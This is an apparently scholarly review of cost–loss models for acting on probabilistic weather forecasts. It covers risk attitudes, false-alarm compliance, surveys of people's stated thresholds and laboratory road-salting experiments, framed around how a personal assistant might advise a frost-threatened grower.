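Attitudes to certainty are harder to account for. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices that depended on how the Dow Jones index moved the next day. In the first, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that would pay $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second choice was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the option with the $75,000 prize.

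Expected utility theory rules out this reversal because taking the same $25,000 from both options in the same circumstances can't change which is better. On this view, anyone who switches has made a mistake in at least one of the choices. But the change also removed certainty from only one option. Someone may value knowing that she will be paid, and it isn't obvious why an adviser should tell her not to. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the switch, because the people choosing were professionals, and Tversky and Kahneman report that the main violations of utility theory appear whether or not experimenters pay people according to their choices. Makins's argument from autonomy about patients also applies equally to growers.

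Still, a mistake can be common and persistent. The best evidence that some departures are mistakes is that they change with how the choice is described. If a grower's threshold is 14% when she thinks of heating as a loss and 3.5% when she thinks of it as a running cost, advice can't follow both on the same night. Answers also vary at random. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55, so some of what looks like an unusual attitude to risk in a single answer is noise.

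Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Darden Ideas to Action's *Understanding Decision-Making*, an article from the University of Virginia's business school, treats overpriced insurance and lottery tickets as fairly minor problems because the sums are usually small. It calls risk seeking over likely losses "the most worrisome pattern", because people who are losing double their bets to avoid accepting the loss. The growers' figures only partly fit this view. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, following the first grower's 14% threshold instead of C/L costs her about $2 a night on average, and following the second grower's 64% threshold costs him $19. But the 3.5% threshold, which is far too cautious on average, costs the first grower $52.

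A sensible test is whether the user keeps to the choice after seeing it described in other ways. An assistant could tell the first grower that a 3.5% threshold means paying for heat on many nights when it costs more than it saves, and that her other answers suggest she would accept more risk if she thought of heating as an extra expense. If she still wants to protect at 3.5% because she sleeps better, her choice looks like a preference. If she is surprised, the choice was probably an effect of how the question was asked. The test can't settle every case, since the assistant's explanation is also a description and may sway her. But it can help distinguish a wish for certainty, which can remain after an explanation, from a misjudged probability, which the explanation should usually correct.

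### Relative Utility Value

Relative economic value assumes a risk-neutral user with a yes/no decision and a fixed loss. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, replace it with Relative Utility Value (RUV), which has the same form and scale but uses average utility instead of average cost:

RUV = (U without a forecast − U with the forecast) / (U without a forecast − U with a perfect forecast)

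The RUV calculation starts by assigning an amount of damage to each possible outcome, so that a major flood can cost more than a minor one. For each forecast, the user chooses how much to spend on protection by finding the amount that gives the highest average utility across all the outcomes in the ensemble. Each dollar spent prevents a fixed number of dollars of damage (the inverse of the cost–loss ratio) until there is no damage left to prevent. The formula uses the utility the user ends up with once the real outcome is known, averaged over many forecasts. RUV exactly equals relative economic value when there is a single fixed loss, protection is full, the user is risk-neutral, forecasts are yes/no and the baseline is the event's past frequency.

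Laugesen and colleagues tested RUV on forecasts of the Murray River's flow at Biggara, Australia, up to 30 days ahead. In the second week of the forecast period, users with cost–loss ratios above 0.6 would have done better to ignore the forecasts if they faced a yes/no decision, but the forecasts helped users with the same ratios who could adjust their spending to the size of the flow. An assistant that treated every problem as a choice between "protect" and "don't protect" could wrongly conclude that a forecast was useless to users who could adjust their spending.

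Risk aversion generally made forecasts more valuable, but often only slightly. For a yes/no decision at a ratio of 0.2, it had almost no effect unless the critical flow was above about 70 cubic metres a second, which is in the top 2% of flows. Above that, where the damage was greater, forecasts were worth more to risk-averse users, especially the most cautious. This agrees with the growers' table, in which attitude to risk hardly matters until the loss is large.

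Their results come from one site and an invented damage curve, and their choice of utility function suits a water agency better than a household. They used u(x) = −e^(−Ax)/A, where x is the financial result and a higher A means more risk aversion. In the all-or-nothing frost decision, this gives a threshold of

(e^(AC) − 1) / (e^(AL) − 1)

The threshold doesn't depend on wealth, so a rich and a poor grower with the same A would get the same advice. With the first grower's loss as the unit of money, the study's three levels of risk aversion (A = 0.3, 1 and 5) give her thresholds of 14.7%, 10.6% and 0.9%. *Cost-Loss Decision Models with Risk Aversion* (Cerdá Tena and Quiroga Gómez, 2008) had already used the same measure of risk aversion for farmers protecting a harvest. Laugesen and colleagues accept that expected utility doesn't describe individual choices well, and suggest prospect theory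 as a possible replacement. They also note that consumers generally take more risks as they get wealthier, and that RUV can use a different function. For personal advice, a function like logarithmic utility is better.

### When false alarms make people stop listening

So far we have assumed that users act whenever the probability passes their threshold, but people who have responded to several false alarms may not. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this behavior to the cost–loss model, starting from Aesop's fable. Responding to a warning costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, while a wolf that kills three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or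 three false alarms.

Let q be the compliance rate, the probability that a user acts on a warning. On a day with a warning, the average cost is

qC + (1 − q)pL

because those who comply pay C and the rest take their chances. If the forecaster warns whenever the probability is above t, forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and c stands for C/L, the average cost as a share of L is

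1/2 + q[c(1 − t) − (1 − t²)/2]

If q is a fixed number, the best t is still c. If the public ignores half of all warnings, no matter how accurate past warnings were, the forecaster has no reason to change the threshold.

The result changes when compliance depends on false alarms. With evenly spread forecasts, the false alarm ratio is (1 − t)/2, so raising the threshold makes warnings more reliable, and more people should then act on them. Roulston and Smith's simplest assumption is that q = t. A forecaster who warns at 20% gets 20% compliance, and one who warns only when certain gets 100%. Putting t in place of q and finding the minimum gives

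t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

When c is very small, this is 1/√3, or about 58%. A user who ought to act at a 1% chance would get a warning only at 58%, because more frequent warnings would have little effect.

If every grower in a district has the first grower's costs and a forecaster must choose one threshold for all of them, the formula gives about 60%.

| Warning threshold | Growers who act on a warning | Average cost per night |
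|---|---|---|
| 17% | All | $917 |
| 17% | 17% | $2,653 |
| 60% | 60% | $2,088 |

Distrust costs each grower $1,736 a night at the lower threshold, and raising the threshold recovers only about a third of that. Persuading growers to tolerate false alarms would therefore save far more money than raising the threshold to prevent them.

Roulston and Smith point out that 58% is close to the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather, which looks much too high for users with low cost–loss ratios. Imperfect compliance might justify that threshold, but their more general model weakens this justification. The model sets q = t^λ, where a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms, and it allows high forecast probabilities to be rare, as they are for severe weather. For a ratio of 0.01, the largest saving from raising the threshold is over 50%, but this occurs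 with common events and fairly tolerant users (λ of about 0.2), and the best threshold is then only about 30%. Justifying a 60% threshold for rare events may require a λ above 3. Users that intolerant respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are very rare, so raising the threshold saves them less than 5%. For users with a ratio of 0.5, raising the threshold saves little in any version of the model.

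Nobody had measured how compliance depends on the warning threshold, and Roulston and Smith call the relationship poorly understood. Compliance may also depend on recent events or on what the neighbours are doing. Their main conclusion doesn't require knowing the exact relationship. A forecaster who says "frost" or "no frost" is assuming something about users' cost–loss ratios and their patience with false alarms. Unless forecasters are willing to state and defend those assumptions, they should issue only probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

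Giving probabilities doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers hear "5%", find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist anyway. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people given probabilities decided better than people given a single best guess, but not as well as they could have.

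*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank working paper, adds two penalties to relative economic value. One grows with each consecutive extreme event that the forecast misses, since a second flood does more harm to a city still recovering from the first. The other, a "mistrust penalty", accounts for lost trust and grows with each consecutive false alarm. According to the World Bank's *README* (2026) for the code, the penalties rise either geometrically, at two levels of severity, or linearly.

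Olivetti and colleagues applied this to five-day forecasts of temperature and wind for cities in South Asia and southern Europe, using about a year of data. They compared ECMWF's physics-based model with its AI model, AIFS. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model was better for users with cheap protection because it caught more of the extremes, while AIFS was better for users with costlier protection because it raised fewer false alarms. The forecasts' value, and often the conclusions about them, depended heavily on the assumed penalties and protection costs.

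Counting runs of false alarms is more realistic than using Roulston and Smith's long-run average, since five false alarms in a row probably damage trust more than five spread over a winter. But the mistrust penalty only increases the loss assigned to false alarms. It doesn't model which later warnings people ignore or what they lose by ignoring them, and its size is an assumption, as the compliance curve was in 2004.

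### Advising one person

Most of the reasons for a high warning threshold don't apply when an adviser serves one person. A public forecaster must set one threshold for people with different stakes and can't discuss last week's false alarm with each of them. A personal assistant can use the first grower's ratio and check whether she acted on the last five warnings, instead of guessing a compliance curve for a whole district.

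It can also prepare her for false alarms. In the earlier example where frost comes on only 5% of nights, about 79% of warnings at her 17% threshold would be false. Unless the assistant tells her to expect this, she may reasonably conclude after a few weeks that it is no good. Knowing the expected rate also lets her check it against the record. Explaining each false alarm afterwards should help too. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as readily to the next warning.

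If she stops acting on warnings anyway, the assistant should first consider that its figures may be wrong. Perhaps heating costs her more than $1,000 once she counts a night without sleep, in which case ignoring a 20% warning is the right decision and her threshold needs correcting. If the figures are right and she is tired of false alarms, a higher threshold might still serve her better than warnings she ignores. The assistant should offer her that choice openly, with an estimate of what it would cost. If it raised the threshold without telling her, she would still believe that no warning meant a risk below 17%, and she might leave the heaters off on a night with a 50% risk that she would have wanted to know about.

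## Surveys of the thresholds people state and how stable they are

The simplest way to learn a person's threshold is to ask for it. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, in *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, asked 74 people for theirs at a Royal Meteorological Society event hosted at ECMWF. Participants considered whether to go to the beach in five days, given some chance of a warm, dry day, and whether to pack up and leave a campsite because dangerous winds might arrive the next day. Before answering, they pictured who would be with them, what they would be doing and how far they would be from home.

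Most respondents said they would plan to go to the beach once the chance of good weather passed about 70%. They would generally leave the campsite at lower probabilities, and Rodwell and colleagues conclude that a forecast presenter should certainly raise the alarm at 30%. When the researchers put the same questions to the public, the answers had a similar spread.

*User decisions* (Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues, 2020) lists some participants' reasons beside their thresholds. One person, who loved beaches in any weather, had a threshold of 0%. Another, who hated sitting in the rain and had three children to transport, needed 70%. At the campsite, a parent who didn't want to spoil the family's fun but feared flying branches chose 50%.

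These answers imply how people weigh the stakes. If staying at home counts as zero and p is the chance of a good day, going to the beach is worthwhile when p times the pleasure of a good day exceeds (1 − p) times the misery of a wet one. A 70% threshold therefore implies that a wet day is about 2.3 times as bad as a good day is good. By the cost–loss rule, someone who leaves the campsite at a 30% chance of dangerous winds thinks sitting through them is a little over three times as bad as cutting the holiday short.

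One participant, who didn't really go camping, would stay at the campsite until the chance of dangerous winds reached 70%, and imagined the family having an adventure holding the tent down. Rodwell and colleagues suggest that such high thresholds may come from a lack of first-hand experience, which will be common when a dangerous event is rare. They add that a presenter might therefore warn people when the chance is less than 30%. Doing so would treat some stated thresholds as mistakes on the evidence of a few comments.

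### The User Brier Score

Rodwell and colleagues wanted to use the thresholds to score forecasts. The ordinary Brier score gives equal weight to every cost–loss ratio from 0 to 1, but few participants had high thresholds. The User Brier Score (UBS) instead weights the ratios according to the thresholds participants stated. It treats each threshold as that person's cost–loss ratio, with costs and losses measured by how they feel to that person.

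The score takes users' expenses from the cost–loss table, measured as a share of L, and compares the average over all users and all forecasts in three cases:

UBS = (expense with the forecast − expense with a perfect forecast) / (expense with the worst forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

The worst forecast is certain and wrong every time. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

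The choice of users matters most when a forecast misses a rare event completely. A forecast of 0% before a gale costs each user 1 − α more than a perfect forecast would have, where α is again C/L. If gales come on 5% of days and users' α averages 0.3, that miss counts about 2.2 times as much in the UBS as in the Brier score, because people with a low α lose the most by being unprepared.

Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) report in *User decisions, and how these could guide developments in probabilistic forecasting* that the UBS was generally worse than the Brier score for ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from 1995 to 2018. Complete misses were a large part of the problem for strong winds, although their frequency halved over the period.

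The UBS is valid only to the extent that people's stated thresholds match their cost–loss ratios. Rodwell and colleagues argue only that stated thresholds are closer to people's real ratios than evenly spread thresholds would be, which is probably true. But if the would-be adventurer at the campsite has misjudged the wind, the score rewards forecasts that suit his mistaken threshold.

### Thresholds among the public

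Morss, Lazo and Demuth asked a much larger group similar questions in a November 2006 online survey of Americans, reported in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*. About half of the 1,465 respondents who used forecasts gave the chance of rain at which they would move tomorrow's picnic indoors. The others gave the chance of frost at which they would cover garden plants that freezing would kill.

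The average threshold was higher for the picnic, where the most common answer was 50%. Answers about the plants had extra peaks at 10% and 100%, so some people would cover them on a slight chance of frost and others only if frost was certain. Morss and colleagues suggest that Americans may have answered the picnic question more consistently because they often see rain probabilities but rarely see temperature probabilities.

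The same respondents then imagined managing a reservoir that might flood a town or growing fruit that might freeze. The damage would cost $100,000. Protection would cost $10,000 for some respondents and $20,000 for others, so it would save money on average if the chance of damage was above 10% or 20%, respectively. Each person saw four probabilities, mixed in random order with other kinds of forecasts.

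| Response to the four probabilities | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protected at 5% and above | 7% |
| Protected at 10% and above | 6% |
| Protected at 20% and above | 13% |
| Protected only at 40% | 36% |
| Never protected | 23% |
| Protected at a lower probability but not at a higher one | 15% |

At a 40% chance, going unprotected costs $40,000 on average, yet 25% of the fruit growers and 37% of the reservoir managers declined to pay for protection. Prospect theory doesn't explain this, because with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates the thresholds would be about 7% and 18%. The true shares may be higher, because Morss and colleagues left out 183 people who refused protection under every forecast, in case they had misunderstood the task.

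Doubling the cost of protection barely changed the answers, perhaps because each respondent saw only one cost and had no real money at stake. In *Examining the use of weather forecasts in decision scenarios* (2010), the journal version of the study, Morss and colleagues conclude that most respondents didn't follow the simplest cost–loss model. If people barely take cost into account when they answer, an assistant would do better to ask for C and L and calculate C/L itself.

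People also act on forecasts that give no probability. When the forecast low was 33°F, one degree above freezing, 72% of the fruit growers protected the crop, and 22% did so when the forecast low was 37°F. They had evidently each guessed how far off the forecast might be and allowed for it. An assistant that gives a calibrated probability removes the need for that guess.

*Communicating Forecast Uncertainty (CoFU) 2* (Lazo, 2024) reports a 2022 repeat of the American survey, with added questions about risk preferences. It doesn't analyze the decision questions, so it doesn't show whether thresholds have changed since 2006.

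### One person, several decisions

Surveys that ask the same people about more than one decision can separate differences between people from differences between situations. Peachey, Schultz and colleagues, in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, asked 92 students in Manchester the picnic question and another about preparing elderly people for dangerous heat. Answers to both questions varied widely, but the most common threshold for the picnic was 60%, while most students gave a threshold between 10% and 50% for the heat.

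*Perception and Use of Uncertainty in Severe Weather Warnings* (Kox, 2018) describes the largest comparison of this kind, a 2014 survey in which 1,342 Berlin residents said when they would protect their plants from frost. Everyone answered for slight and severe frost, and for ordinary and valuable plants.

| Scenario | Would not act at all | Mean threshold of the rest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
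| Slight frost, ordinary plants | 22.8% | 46.4% | 24.4 points |
| Severe frost, ordinary plants | 11.9% | 38.8% | 29.7 points |
| Slight frost, valuable plants | 23.1% | 39.9% | 26.6 points |
| Severe frost, valuable plants | 12.6% | 35.7% | 30.5 points |

Higher stakes lowered the thresholds, as the cost–loss rule predicts. The effect was probably larger than the difference in means, because some people would act only if the frost was severe, and their thresholds were likely to be high, which would have raised the mean for severe frost. Even so, the means differ by at most 11 points, while the standard deviation within each scenario is 24 to 31 points. An assistant that used the average Berliner's threshold would be far off for many Berliners, even if it knew exactly how severe the frost would be.

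These results don't support the idea that inexperience produces high thresholds. Berliners with more experience of severe weather had higher thresholds, especially for severe frost, and so did those with a garden or balcony. Kox suggests they may have felt more secure because they had already taken precautions or because frost was familiar to them. But the survey asked about experience of events such as thunderstorms and violent gusts, not frost. Perhaps people who have never faced a danger and people who have come through it unharmed both underrate it.

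Professionals don't agree on a threshold either. In 2012, Kox and his colleagues surveyed 161 members of German emergency services about when they would start preparations. Fewer than 10% would start at a probability of 40% or lower, and 55% would wait until it was above 70%. Kox points out that the costs and benefits of their work often fall on different organizations, and that false alarms and missed events are hard to price. This may help explain why people whose job is to prevent disasters would wait so long. "Preparations" could also mean anything from a phone call to calling out extra crews.

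The staff in that survey thought that "possible" meant 36.5% on average and "likely" 57.8%, but individual answers for each word covered almost the whole scale. So a user who asks for a warning when frost is "likely" hasn't yet given a specific probability as a threshold.

### The same question asked twice

None of these weather surveys included a follow-up with the same people, so they can't show whether someone who says 40% today would say 60% next month. The best evidence on stability comes from general risk-tolerance questions, mostly about money.

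*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used two such sets of answers. In the US Survey of Consumer Finances, people chose one of four statements about how much financial risk they would take, from "substantial" to none. Interviewers asked in 2007 and again in 2009, and in 3,712 households the same person answered both times. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47. In the second interview, 41% chose a different statement, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. Younger people changed their answers more often (53% of those under 40, against 34% of those aged 60 and over).

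The Basel–Berlin study used a finer scale, from 0 to 10, and a shorter gap of six months. Among the 109 people who took the retest in Berlin, a third changed their answer by at least two points and one in six by at least three. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.54.

A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their first answers did not help predict their second. Correlations around 0.5 mean that one answer contains information about a person but also a lot of noise. Bakshi and colleagues found that AI financial advisers pass much of this noise into their advice.

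### Real change and response error

Some of those people may really have changed their minds. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two American interviews, and a person who has lost a job or half their savings has good reason to accept less risk. The average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale, so there was no large overall shift, but real changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

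A simple model can roughly separate real changes in attitude from random error. Suppose each answer is the person's true attitude plus a random error. The answer's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true attitude. If we scale the answers to have a variance of 1, the change between two answers with correlation r has a variance of 2(1 − r), which is 1.06 for the American panel.

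Bakshi and colleagues pooled the retests from Basel and Berlin and got a correlation of 0.57. If that is the answer's reliability over a short period, error alone would produce a variance of 2(1 − 0.57) = 0.86, or about 80% of the change. With a reliability of 0.68, the average for stated measures of risk-taking in the same study, error would account for about 60%. The rest would be real change. These shares are approximate because they apply the reliability of one question, asked in Switzerland and Germany, to a different question asked in America.

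If a user's answer changes because their attitude has changed, an assistant should use the latest answer. If the change is only error, it should use the average of the old and new answers, which is better than either alone.

Averaging several questions has the same effect, because errors in different directions partly cancel while the person's attitude is in every answer. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k questions, each with reliability ρ:

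kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Three questions as reliable as the American one would have a combined reliability of 0.73, and ten would have 0.90. The formula requires that the questions measure the same attitude and that their errors are independent. Answers to ten questions in a row on a bad afternoon would probably share an error, so asking a few questions on different days may be more reliable.

The same reasoning shows how much a grower could save by averaging several answers. Suppose the first grower's right threshold is 17%, but her answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, using a single answer costs her an average of $6,000 × 0.1²/2, or $30, a night more than using the right threshold. Averaging four independent answers cuts this to $7.50. The first few questions bring most of the gain, and choosing each question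 based on her earlier answers can make them more informative.

Averaging a person's answers doesn't remove errors that repeat. A grower who thinks a 30% chance of frost means frost for 30% of the night will make the same mistake in every answer, so her answers may look very reliable.

### Stated attitudes and behavior in tasks

Economists have often preferred to measure people's attitudes to risk by observing their behavior. In a behavioral task, people choose between gambles or play a game, such as inflating a virtual balloon that earns more money with each pump until it bursts. Such a task might seem a better guide to these attitudes than a survey question, because real money is usually at stake.

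The full Basel–Berlin study, with 1,507 adults, gave little support to this view. Frey and colleagues (2017) compared 39 measures of risk-taking and found only weak correlations between what people said about themselves and how they behaved in the tasks. The stated measures correlated much more strongly with one another and with real risky habits such as smoking. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found that, across six of the tasks, people who took more risk than others in one did not consistently do so in the rest, partly because they changed strategies between tasks.

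Bakshi and colleagues note that reviews and large studies also find stated measures more stable over time than behavioral tasks. Instability weakens correlations. If a question has a reliability of 0.57 and a task 0.5, the expected correlation between them is at most √(0.57 × 0.5), or about 0.53, even if they measure the same attitude. Some of the disagreement may therefore be noise. But Pedroni and colleagues also suggest that people may partly construct their preferences when asked, in which case there may be no single attitude for every method to measure.

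A short game is therefore a poor substitute for an assistant's questions about the decision at hand. A grower who pumps the balloon until it bursts may be doing so for fun rather than out of a high tolerance for loss.

### What a stated threshold leaves out

People answering a survey don't face the consequences of their choices. A Berliner asked at what probability she would carry her plants indoors doesn't have to get out of bed if she says 20%, or lose any plants if she says 80%. Kox suspects that people might take fewer risks in real life, but a survey can't measure the difference.

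The options a survey offers also limit the answers people can give. The lowest threshold that Morss and colleagues offered for the picnic and the plants was 10%, which is above the 2% to 5% that Richardson reports for orchardists. Someone with a lot to lose and cheap protection could not choose a threshold low enough to fit their situation.

Many people would also take more than one action. According to *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people with experience of tornadoes wouldn't take shelter at a 10% chance, but would look for more information and pass it on. Their threshold for seeking information is lower than their threshold for taking shelter, so an assistant should ask about each action separately.

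Thresholds can also reflect opinions about forecasts. In Berlin, thresholds were higher among people who thought forecasters use probabilities to hide a lack of knowledge, and among those who wanted to hear only whether the event would happen. Kox reads a high threshold as a willingness to take risks, but these people may instead distrust the forecast probability. Context can also change how people see a probability. Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut (2022), in *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public*, found that people viewed low-probability warnings more favorably after learning that weather services typically issue warnings at low probabilities.

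Even people who understand and trust the forecast can state the same threshold for different reasons. At an online workshop in 2020, Rodwell and colleagues let 27 participants choose their own decisions about strong winds. One would secure the sun canopy at a wedding at a 10% chance, because so much could go wrong. Another would pack a windproof jacket at 10%, because packing it is so little trouble. The first threshold is low because L is large, and the second because C is small. An assistant that recorded only "10%" for each would have no basis for advising the second person if the jacket had to be bought at the airport.

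## Laboratory experiments with probabilities and recommendations

In a laboratory, unlike in most surveys, experimenters can pay people according to their decisions. They can also compare how well people do when given a probability, a recommendation or both. Much of this research uses a game in which the player runs a company that salts a town's roads in winter.

### The road-salting task

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, tried the game on 51 students at Pennsylvania State University. Each night, the player saw a forecast of the low temperature and decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salting the roads. A player who hadn't salted when the temperature fell below freezing lost from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday night to 10,000 on a Wednesday night, depending on how much people would need the roads the next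 morning. The cost–loss ratio therefore varied from 50% to 10% over the week. Students played three games of 30 nights and earned a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left at the end of one randomly chosen game.

All the students saw the same temperature forecasts, but some learned more about the uncertainty. One group knew only that the forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. A second group also saw the likely size of each night's error, and a third saw that plus the probability of freezing.

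Roulston and colleagues judged how well the players decided by calculating the profit that each player's decisions would bring on average, given the true probabilities. They did not rely on actual earnings because a reckless player can be lucky. The average profit was 14,180 tokens a game for the first group, 15,590 for the second and 15,840 for the third, although the three groups finished with almost identical balances.

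The second and third groups also took less risk. If the probability of freezing is p and the penalty is L, leaving the roads unsalted adds L²p(1 − p) to the variance of the player's profit, while salting adds nothing. The variance was over a quarter lower for players who saw the size of each night's error. Their decisions brought a higher average profit with less risk, so those decisions were better for cautious players as well as for those who cared only about the average.

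Showing students the probability of freezing as well as the likely error made no significant difference, but the groups of 15 to 19 were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington later adapted the game. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used this version in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* to study how people respond when forecasts become less accurate. Salting costs $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads always costs $6,000. The first grower faced the same stakes, so the threshold with the lowest average cost is again 17%.

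### Four ways to present a forecast

LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes an experiment in which 304 students played a game, making decisions for 120 nights. Each student earned a dollar for every $1,000 of game money above $24,000 at the end. LeClerc analyzed data from 284 students, excluding 20 whose own temperature estimates suggested they weren't taking the game seriously.

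All the students saw a temperature forecast. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the probability of freezing ("20% chance"), and a third saw the same figure as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth group also saw a recommendation to salt or not to salt, from a computer program that used the 17% threshold. LeClerc told this group that the program took costs and uncertainty into account, but not what threshold it used.

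The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half the nights and by twice that for the other half. Some students saw the more accurate forecasts first, and others saw them second. LeClerc measured how much more each student's choices would cost on average than the best choices.

| What players saw with the temperature | Average shortfall per night, accurate forecasts first | Average shortfall per night, inaccurate forecasts first |
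|---|---|---|
| Probability | $223 | $309 |
| Frequency | $205 | $283 |
| Recommendation | $293 | $276 |
| Nothing else | $330 | $316 |

LeClerc's main conclusions rest on the 150 students who saw the accurate forecasts first. Of these, those who saw a probability or frequency did significantly better than those who saw only a temperature. The frequency group also did better than the recommendation group, but the difference between the probability and recommendation groups wasn't statistically significant.

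Among the other 134 students, the format made no significant difference, and the recommendation group had the smallest average shortfall. With both orders weighted equally, players who saw a probability did $57 a night better than those who saw only a temperature, and $18 better than those who got a recommendation. The experiment is decent evidence for adding a probability to a temperature, but weak evidence that a probability works better than a recommendation.

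Seeing the probability of freezing didn't help players on every kind of night. When it was between 17% and 23%, players who saw it left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. The players who saw the probability still did better overall, because they wasted less salt on lower-risk nights and salted more often on higher-risk ones. Mistakes near the threshold also cost little. Failing to salt at a 20% chance of freezing costs an extra $200 on average, compared with $1,400 at 40%.

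LeClerc asked the players afterward how they had decided. Of the 155 who had seen a probability or frequency, only two described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Another 34 described a cutoff for the chance of freezing. These cutoffs averaged 31% in the probability group and 27% in the frequency group, both well above 17%.

### Explaining the recommendation

The recommendations may have failed because players didn't know where the advice came from. In a second experiment, LeClerc gave some players the calculation behind the 17% threshold. Others read that following the advice would benefit them in the long run even though it would often lead them to salt on nights without a freeze, much as a fair coin can come up heads many times in a row. A third group got the recommendations without an explanation, and a fourth got only temperatures.

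Neither explanation helped much. Among the 164 students he analyzed, the average cost per night was $1,075 with the calculation, $1,074 with the long-run explanation, $1,082 with the recommendation alone and $1,094 with only a temperature. These differences were not statistically significant. But the players didn't completely ignore the recommendations. On nights when the chance of freezing was close to 17%, players given only the recommendation chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw only a temperature.

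A third experiment, with 170 students in the analysis, combined the recommendation with a probability or a frequency. The average cost was $1,034 with the probability and $1,054 with the frequency, compared with $1,121 for players who saw only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination keeps the advantages of both formats.

The experiment cannot fully support that conclusion, because no group saw a probability without a recommendation, so the improvement could have come entirely from the probability. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, an earlier conference summary of the three experiments, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) say that adding recommendations to uncertainty estimates brought no further improvement. Players who saw both a probability and a recommendation also remained reluctant to salt at low probabilities. When the chance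 of freezing was 17% to 23%, they left the roads unsalted on 51% to 60% of nights, about the same as players who saw only a temperature (55%).

### False alarms in the laboratory

At a 17% threshold, most recommendations to salt turn out to be unnecessary. The program recommended salting on 42 of the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, and 25 of those 42 nights stayed above freezing. On average, players followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it.

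LeClerc's next experiment, published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), tested whether fewer false alarms would help, as Roulston and Smith's compliance model predicts. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%. Different groups got recommendations based on thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, with or without the probability of freezing, and another group saw only a temperature. The experiment lasted 60 nights, and the analysis covered 354 of the 388 students.

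| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendations to salt | False alarm ratio | Average cost if followed exactly | Actual cost, recommendation alone | Actual cost, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Players who saw only a temperature had an average cost of $1,084. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, which was not statistically significant, while showing the probability at the 20% threshold saved $59. The probability also made players more likely to follow the recommendation. LeClerc compared how often players agreed with the advice with how often players who hadn't seen it made the same choice. At the 20% threshold, agreement was 11% higher with the recommendation alone and 20% higher when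 players also saw the probability.

This was a weak test of the compliance model. The chance of freezing never exceeded 51%, so even a much higher threshold couldn't make the warnings very reliable. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed a third of the recommendations but reduced the false alarm ratio by only four percentage points. The measure of compliance also counts following advice not to salt, but the model covers only whether people act on warnings.

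The bottom row of the table matters more for personal advice. Following the 40% recommendations exactly would have cost $1,138 a night, but players who also saw the probability paid only $997, almost as little as those whose recommendations used the correct threshold. Seeing the probability let them overrule bad advice, so an assistant that may have the wrong threshold for its user has a good reason to show the probability next to its recommendation. However, players also overruled good advice. At the 20% threshold, they paid $71 a night more than if they had followed it.

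### When a recommendation works better

The effect of a recommendation also depends on what people would do without one. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, studied this with a simpler game that didn't mention weather. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 75 tokens for half the students and 25 for the rest, for cost–loss ratios of 75% and 25%.

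All the students knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%. With no other information, the cheaper choice on average (the "usual choice") is to take the risk when protection costs 75 and to buy it when it costs 25. A forecast is most useful in the rounds when the opposite choice is better.

The 240 students in the first study saw the probability for each round, a recommendation, both, or neither. The table shows how often they made the better choice.

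| Better choice in the round | Neither | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 75: take the risk (usual) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Cost 75: pay (exception) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Cost 25: pay (usual) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
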